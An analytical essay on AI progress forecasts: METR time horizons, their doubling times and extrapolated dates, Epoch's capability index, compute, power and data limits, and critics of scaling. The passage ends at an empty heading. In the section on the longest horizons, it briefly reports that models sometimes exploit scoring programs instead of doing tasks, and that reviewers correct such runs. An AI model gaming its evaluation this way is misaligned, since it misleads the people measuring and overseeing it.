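Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/k).

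These curves are shallow, so a model's 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. Length predicts success only loosely, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR excludes long tasks that are just many short ones, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems.

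Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The table gives rounded 50% horizons. All but the last come from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
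|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Estimates of the doubling time therefore depend heavily on which models a forecaster includes. METR's first trend line, which covered 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, gave 196 days over the whole series but only 89 days for models released since 2024.

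Part of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

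In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays an extrapolated date by less than six weeks if the horizon doubles every four months. The more serious problem is that METR's results depend increasingly on its choice of analysis as models come close to mastering the whole task suite.

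METR released an updated chart with a new set of tasks in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review account, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

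These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the earlier series fairly well. The increase from 16 hours in March to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, is 1.3 doublings in about six months, or one doubling every four to five months. Since 16 hours was a minimum for Mythos Preview, the true growth may have been slower.

### The dates this implies

With a doubling time of D months, the formula for extending a trend to a threshold becomes:

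months to wait = D × log2(target / current horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours and a working month about 167. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the 50% horizon must double 3.4 times to reach a working month and 7.0 times to reach a working year. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, so it must double 5.8 and 9.4 times to reach the same lengths.

| Doubling time | One month, 50% | One year, 50% | One month, 80% | One year, 80% |
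|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 | August 2029 | September 2031 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each date by about ten months if the doubling time is four months, and by 17 months if it is seven.

Even an 80% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short. If Mythos Preview's curve kept its shape up to 99%, its horizon at that success rate would be under four minutes. With a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would then reach a working month around the start of 2030. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar.

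Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last. They argue that a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this view in a spring 2026 essay. One reader replied that a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and lead a project lasting years. The analogy is good but inconclusive, because the skills that separate junior from senior programmers may be ones that AI learns easily.

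Growth could also level off, following an S-shaped curve. METR has not fitted one because it has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sound reason not to predict a ceiling from the chart, but it does not rule one out.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

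Another way to check the pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a plain average would depend on which ones each model happened to take. Epoch AI's description of a maths-only index, built to be comparable with the ECI, shows how statisticians handle this:

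chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fitting all the values together lets researchers compare two models that took different tests, if other models' results link those tests.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Five ECI points have roughly matched one doubling of the 80% horizon, so these rates correspond to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. These times agree well with the horizon chart but don't independently confirm it, because the conversion comes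 from the same models.

The ECI has no obvious threshold for AGI, because a score of, say, 180 does not correspond to any particular kind of work. Forecasters therefore tend to convert it into a time horizon, but the conversion can be inaccurate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, but the actual figure was about half that.

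Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- the maths index
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine learning code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all others, and a third was a line that could bend at most once. The other five grew steeper over time, ranging from a curve that bends only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

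A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It also tried several ways of choosing which models to count, and checked whether leaving out a small part of the data changed the ranking of the curves.

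Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

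This favours a doubling time closer to four months than to seven. The best-performing model has a constant rate after the jump, so this does not show that the doubling time will keep shrinking. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, and over five years they would give much earlier dates. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of maths and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes those fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and progress may have been slower elsewhere.

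### What a longer horizon does not show

Nobody has established what time horizon would amount to AGI. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its suite covers only fields in which models are fairly strong. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If the growth rates are the same, a field that lags a hundredfold behind software would reach software's current level in 27 months at a four-month doubling time, or 47 months at a seven-month one. Second Thoughts questions whether the rates are the same, pointing out that the price of wind turbines has fallen more slowly than that of transistors. The trend is therefore more useful for forecasting the Automated Coder, whose work resembles METR's tasks, than for forecasting AGI.

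Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. GPT-5's results partly support him, since the model failed every time at a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and succeeded every time at another third. But across the whole suite, success falls as tasks get longer, so human time has some value as a measure of difficulty for tasks of the same general kind.

A related worry is that the tasks are much tidier than real work. METR scored them for "messiness" out of 16, and its two main sets averaged 3.2. None scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features of ordinary jobs that the tasks mostly leave out, such as dealing with other people, using scarce resources carefully and facing consequences for mistakes. METR accepts most of this. It found that models do worse on messier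 tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

METR's newer work includes some of what was missing. In November it asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July METR compared how much people and models had to spend to speed up the training of a small language model, which is the goal of a long-running public contest. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. At best, models were cheaper only for budgets below about $3,300, and some made no real progress, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest is only one task,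 and METR tested models older than Astra on it. Still, these results suggest that the trend is a weaker guide to how well models choose what to do than to how well they carry out a well-specified job.

Witkin also criticises the human timings, which he says come from a very small and unrepresentative group. METR says its testers are skilled but agrees that their times are probably too long, because an employee who knows a project would finish sooner than an outsider. If every time were five times too long, the true horizon would be five times shorter, and forecast dates would be about nine months later at a four-month doubling time. The growth rate would change only if the times for long and short tasks were wrong by different factors.

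The longest horizons also rest on very few tasks. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called such measurements "extremely noisy". With a four-month doubling time, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 16 moves the date when the horizon reaches a working month from May to August 2027. Starting from 55 hours moves it to September 2026, which looks too early if the best models were still at about a week in November. METR (2026) had already said the suite was nearly saturated and needed longer tasks. The November tasks should help, though their lengths are partly estimates, and errors in those estimates would carry over into the horizon.

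Models also sometimes exploit the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs and correct their scores. These corrections matter because the curve is so shallow that a small change in success rate can move the horizon a lot. For example, if reviewers rejected enough of Mythos Preview's successes to lower its success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 40%, and the curve kept its shape, its horizon would drop from 16 hours to about 10. At a four-month doubling time, that is a delay of under three months, which matters little for a date in 2030 but is as large as many of the gaps between one leading model and the next.

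### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He used records from OpenAI and Google of how often their agents succeed at the companies' own research tasks. He estimated that the 80% horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the ECI were roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths by more than a hundredfold.

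OpenAI's data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in September, and a November update with the same main title. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These published figures broadly support Naam's estimate for OpenAI. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and running METR's type of curve through the two points gives the following horizons:

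| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are much less certain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. They also depend on how many tasks were impossible. If one task in ten was too vague for anyone to complete, the October figure would rise from 16 to 26 minutes. Naam had already adjusted his figure for such tasks and for faulty tools, and says the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions. His Google figure covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend.

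Some of the gap comes from measuring different things. METR's task lengths are based on how long outsiders take, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, this alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The longer horizons in the comparison are also predictions from the ECI, and Todd's similar prediction for Mythos Preview was too high by about a factor of two. OpenAI also counts how often agents finish without human help, which is a stricter test if a brief correction from a researcher would have been enough.

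Success rates also vary widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference systems, the software that runs finished models. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks became harder, the figures understate progress.

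Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more important, because a constant gap would only delay the dates. A 33-fold difference is five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Whether the evidence shows a widening gap depends on the success rate used. At 50%, OpenAI's figures imply a doubling time of about five months, close to the benchmark trend. In October 2026, its agents reached a horizon on real work that the best models had reached on METR's tasks in mid-2025. At 80%, the horizon barely grew, so agents became able to attempt much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

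If the trends in OpenAI's data continue, agents will complete tasks that take a person a working month 50% of the time in about May 2029 and 80% of the time in 2041. The first date is two years later than the benchmark trend gives with a four-month doubling time. Neither date deserves much confidence, because both rest on seven months of data from one company. But in October 2026 agents failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that take a researcher between half a day and a day, which counts against the forecast that they will handle a month of research by mid-2027.

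## Larger models and more computation as a route

People who expect the trends in computation and task length to continue usually argue that companies will keep scaling, by training larger models with more computation and data and letting them think for longer. Scaling leads to AGI only if these inputs keep improving models, companies can keep increasing them for long enough, and the improvement spreads from the tasks companies train on to nearly everything people can do.

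Benjamin Todd makes a detailed case for this route in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2035, and that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10% is overconfident.

### Four ways to use more computation

Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent scaffolding.

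Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If past growth continues, someone could train a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP by about 2028, roughly 1,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. Better algorithms would raise the effective increase to about 300,000-fold, as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Pretraining runs have grown more slowly recently, which Todd attributes to companies finding better uses for their chips. He doubts that pretraining has stopped working. His evidence, which is indirect, is that Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend, and the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

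Reinforcement learning on reasoning trains models on problems with checkable answers. The correct solutions can then help train the next model, which eases the shortage of text. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs, but o1 scored 70%, about as well as the PhDs. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, years sooner than Todd had predicted. Some of that speed came from raising reinforcement learning's share of training compute, from a tiny fraction in 2024 to most of it now. The compute used for reinforcement learning can therefore no longer grow faster than the total.

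Companies can also let a trained model reason for longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could usefully reason for about a minute and o1 for about an hour, or 10,000 tokens. OpenAI reported using over 100 billion tokens on its claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which at 10,000 tokens an hour is more than 1,100 years of continuous reasoning. A developer can then train the next model to give immediately the answers that the previous one reached through long reasoning, let the new model reason for longer still, and repeat the process. DeepMind used much the same method to make AlphaZero superhuman at Go.

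Scaffolding is the software that gives an agent its memory and tools. Small gains in an agent's reliability at each step greatly improve its chances of completing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. These figures assume that one mistake ruins the task, but real agents catch some of their errors.

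Todd expects at least one more driver by 2030, because researchers have found a new one every year or two and start looking when an old one weakens. This reasonably describes the past decade, but the forecast depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that these methods work but argues that the gains that take little computation are almost used up. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times more computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. With computation on a logarithmic scale, the second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement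 learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first because it cost so little compared with pretraining. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds about 9% to the total bill. Once the two cost the same, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimates that matching the gain between successive GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining, would need a million times more reinforcement learning. Companies can still let models think for longer, but they pay for it every time someone uses the model.

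In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought companies could still increase the computation used for reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. The strong results of 2026 therefore don't contradict his prediction. He also said that computation might become about half as important a source of progress as before, and that a new way to scale could change his forecast.

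Ord's figures for the returns are less reliable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and that Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points. Training methods also improve. In one study of smaller models, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, and doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

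Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost as little as $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate this fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on tests than in general use.

Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives yearly gains of about threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware, which together multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. At Todd's rate of twelvefold a year, the same gain takes 11 months. An end to spending growth would therefore slow the growth of effective compute by about 40%, or by more if researchers need ever more computation to find better algorithms. Ord's prediction looks plausible if it means that computation will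 contribute less to progress, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop.

### How long the inputs can grow

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimates that a training run could reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The table gives the study's range for each constraint and compares it with Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Latency, the unavoidable delay in each training step, limits training speed because some steps have to wait for others.

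| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20–600 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40–4,000 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200–10,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120–400,000 |
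| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000–200,000 |

If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply only if they last longer, use chips more efficiently or take a larger share of the total.

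That share cannot rise for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their share doubled every year, they would use all of it in about two years. A company can also move chips from serving customers to training, but revenue from those customers pays for the chips. If training runs grow fivefold a year until mid-2027 and 2.5-fold a year after that, they would still reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2030, so the 2024 estimate would hold even with a substantial slowdown.

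Chips may become even scarcer. 80,000 Hours reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already uses about half of its most advanced capacity for them. After one more doubling of AI chip production, growth will depend on new factories. These need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Even at maximum output, ASML might support growth in chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, total computation would grow about 1.5-fold a year. This estimate comes largely from the industry analyst Dylan Patel, and Todd presents it as a possibility.

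By the ratio in Epoch AI's study, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take the equivalent of about 22 million H100 chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock in January 2026 at just over 15 million. One of the largest data centres, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of about 700,000. But Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, one site would hold the equivalent of 22 million H100s in about three years.

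The Epoch AI study expected electric power to be the first constraint on training runs. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips should cut the power needed by a factor of four, simpler number formats by two and longer runs by three, which leaves a 200-fold increase, or about 6 GW. American data centre capacity might grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, and one company might put a quarter of the remaining 30 GW, or about 8 GW, into a single run.

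The margin is thin, but the power supply for AI has grown quickly since. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so 30 GW in the United States by 2030 now looks modest. Todd notes that another tenfold expansion after 2028 could take 40% of American electricity. Companies could pay two or three times the usual price, since electricity is a small part of their costs, but they would still have to build the power stations.

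The supply of text is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020. At the ratio of data to parameters in Hoffmann's scaling law, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. The web holds about 500 trillion words, or 650 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI expects it to grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is low quality, and one pass through all of it would only just be enough. Images, video and repeated passes would add more data, as would solutions that models generate and check themselves, though mainly in fields where a program can do the checking.

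Money may prove the hardest limit to predict. A training run at Todd's 2028 scale would cost $6–10 billion, but the data centre for it would cost about $60 billion, and a further hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computation by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. The big cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings that quarter than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, but then growth depends on lenders and shareholders continuing to expect large returns.

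Construction time could slow growth in computation well before a lack of money does. A company can rent a few hundred chips immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns. Investors who want to see returns before committing more would therefore wait longer each time. By this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of chips in about 2035 instead of 2030. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's stock of computation was growing 2.2-fold a year, but spending has since sped up, and by late 2026 OpenAI's spending on computation was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

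Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued growth in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy as feasible until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### AGI by 2030 or a slowdown

Todd concludes from these limits that either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows significantly, because computation and the number of researchers can't keep growing at present rates much beyond then. OpenAI's staff rose from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no profession can keep growing tenfold every four years. On this view, the best chance of reaching AGI comes while the inputs are growing fastest. AI companies are racing to build models that can earn enough to fund their successors, or do the research themselves, before the inputs run short.

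Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, and each tenfold increase over a wide range is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. The chance of AGI in a given year is then proportional to the number of tenfold increases that year. The table compares Todd's current growth rates with two possible slowdowns. The algorithm rate of 1.5 is an assumption.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time to match two years of current progress | Progress in ten years, in years at the current pace |
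|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 2 years | 10 |
| 1.5x | 3x | 3.3 years | 6.1 |
| 1.5x | 1.5x | 6.1 years | 3.3 |

These results fit Todd's estimates of three to five years if only computation slows and five to seven if research slows too. They also show that a slowdown is a poor reason to expect little progress in the 2030s. Even in the bottom row, the decade brings as much progress as 2023 to 2026, the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

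Todd's probabilities for 80,000 Hours point the same way. He gives about 40% to a fast scenario, with transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a medium one, with it arriving before 2036, and 30% to everything else, though he says each figure could easily move by 25 points. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, its yearly chance is about 15%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the medium scenario gives it an even chance over the next six years, or about 11% a year, which is a modest decline for a period he calls crucial.

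The two outcomes aren't exclusive, since progress could slow in 2029 and AGI could still arrive in 2033. Other outcomes are also possible. AI that earns trillions of dollars could pay for enough factories and power stations to keep the inputs growing, as Todd accepts. Governments could impose a slowdown while the inputs were still plentiful, or somebody could find a way of learning that needs far less computation. The narrower claim that several limits will probably tighten at around the same time still holds, so a forecaster should expect a lower yearly chance of AGI after 2030 than before it, unless AI has begun to speed up its own development.

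### Does the improvement carry over?

This growth could still produce systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Todd considers this the strongest argument against his view. Reinforcement learning suits work that a program can check, but most jobs also include work whose success can't be tested quickly, such as deciding what to build or running a project for a year. If coding takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only 1.8 times as much done. If AI stayed this uneven, it would remain a tool. Its revenue would level off once it had taken over the checkable work, and investment would then level off too.

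Many researchers doubted in 2025 that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research from March 2025 (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to Landymore's *Tip the Scales*, 76% answered that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

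The survey question in AAAI (2025) had no date, so the result is not a timeline, although it is often quoted as one. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". The answers also depend on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing, and a respondent who took the phrase to mean pretraining might count those models as a new approach. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of respondents were from universities, 19% were from corporate research and about 20% were students. They know the field well, but few would have seen what the leading companies were testing.

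According to The Decoder, the accompanying report listed these weaknesses: models plan badly over long periods, cannot learn continuously, have no structured memory of past events and lack a deep understanding of the physical world.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has long made the last of these arguments. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so a language model would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could often say what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 could do so easily. This refuted his example, though describing how objects move is much easier than handling them. LeCun prefers world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. Despite his doubts about language models, he thought in 2025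 that AGI might be "several years" away.

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a model that needs vast amounts of training to master a task has shown less intelligence than a person who learns it in an afternoon. Yarrow Bouchard, who argues against short timelines on the Effective Altruism Forum, also emphasizes learning efficiency.

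Language models learn from far more text than people do. Someone who read three or four words a second during every waking hour for 20 years would get through about 1.5 billion words. Hoffmann's 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 700 times as many, and it was small by today's standards. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people also learn from sight and touch and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Inefficient learning is tolerable when there is plenty of data, since what a model learns once can be copied to every instance. It matters much more in a job where the only training material is what happened at one company last month.

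Current models lack continual learning. Developers fix a model's parameters before release, so the model doesn't improve with months of practice as a new employee would. It can only read notes or earlier conversations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards this as a major bottleneck. Todd thinks that more pretraining, combined with letting models read much more material at once, might get around it.

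The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that scaling has stopped working. OpenAI claimed in September that an internal model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a stricter test, a set of 50 unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI listed six of them as solved by AI that month. The evidence of progress outside mathematics and coding is more anecdotal. In January, Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said that AI's work was garbage beyond the first few sentences. By May, he said that agents did in hours or days what people with advanced finance degrees used to do in weeks or months. According to 80,000 Hours, a New York Times test in March found that most people preferred AI's prose to passages by famous novelists.

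These examples suggest that some improvement carries over, though Griffin's is one executive's impression, and writing a pleasing passage doesn't show that a model can write a novel. The gains are also uneven. In METR's November tests, models failed to design a single useful test of AI. The evidence supports scaling as a route to AI that does a great deal of valuable work, but it is still unclear whether scaling also leads to AI that can learn any job.

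### If AGI needs a new method

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that critics of this route could be right and AGI could still come soon. LeCun thinks AGI will use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. Either would require an advance about as large as the transformer in 2017 or modern deep learning around 2010. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has, which the AI Futures Project also applies to trends. If the last such advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next one is *a* / (*a* + *t*).

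| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander stresses the 25% dates, which are about as early as many forecasts that assume language models are enough. He expects the actual wait to be shorter, since the field has far more researchers than it had in 2010 and AI is beginning to help them. He also thinks the new method would mature quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building up the computing power they now have. If scaling stalled, every leading company would turn to the alternatives its researchers had already proposed.

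This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the need for a new method that AGI must be decades away, but it is weaker as a forecast. The rule relies on a single interval for each kind of advance, and it predicts when another advance of that size will come, which may not be the one AGI needs. A new method might also run badly on chips designed for transformers. Byrnes allowed three to six years to get from a new idea to mature systems, which would move the earliest date in the table from 2029 to between 2032 and 2035. The same formula also leaves a one-in-four chance that an advance as large as the transformer will not come until after 2053.

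## Training in virtual environments as a route

Some researchers expect AGI to come just from scaling up an existing method, reinforcement learning in virtual environments. These environments are simulated worlds, games and software workspaces where an AI agent acts and receives a score. They argue that the supply of human-written text is limited, and a training run of the size that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030 would use roughly everything on the web. An agent in a simulated world produces new experience with every attempt, for as long as somebody pays for the computation.

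A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token as it trains in a virtual environment. With 10^27 FLOP, about twice the computation that trained Grok 4, it would generate five quadrillion tokens, nearly eight times as much text as the web holds. How much the model learns from this text depends on the tasks and on how reliable the scoring is.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, had both good tasks and a scorer that is never wrong. Few other kinds of work have such a scorer. According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks every step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

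### One training loop, step by step

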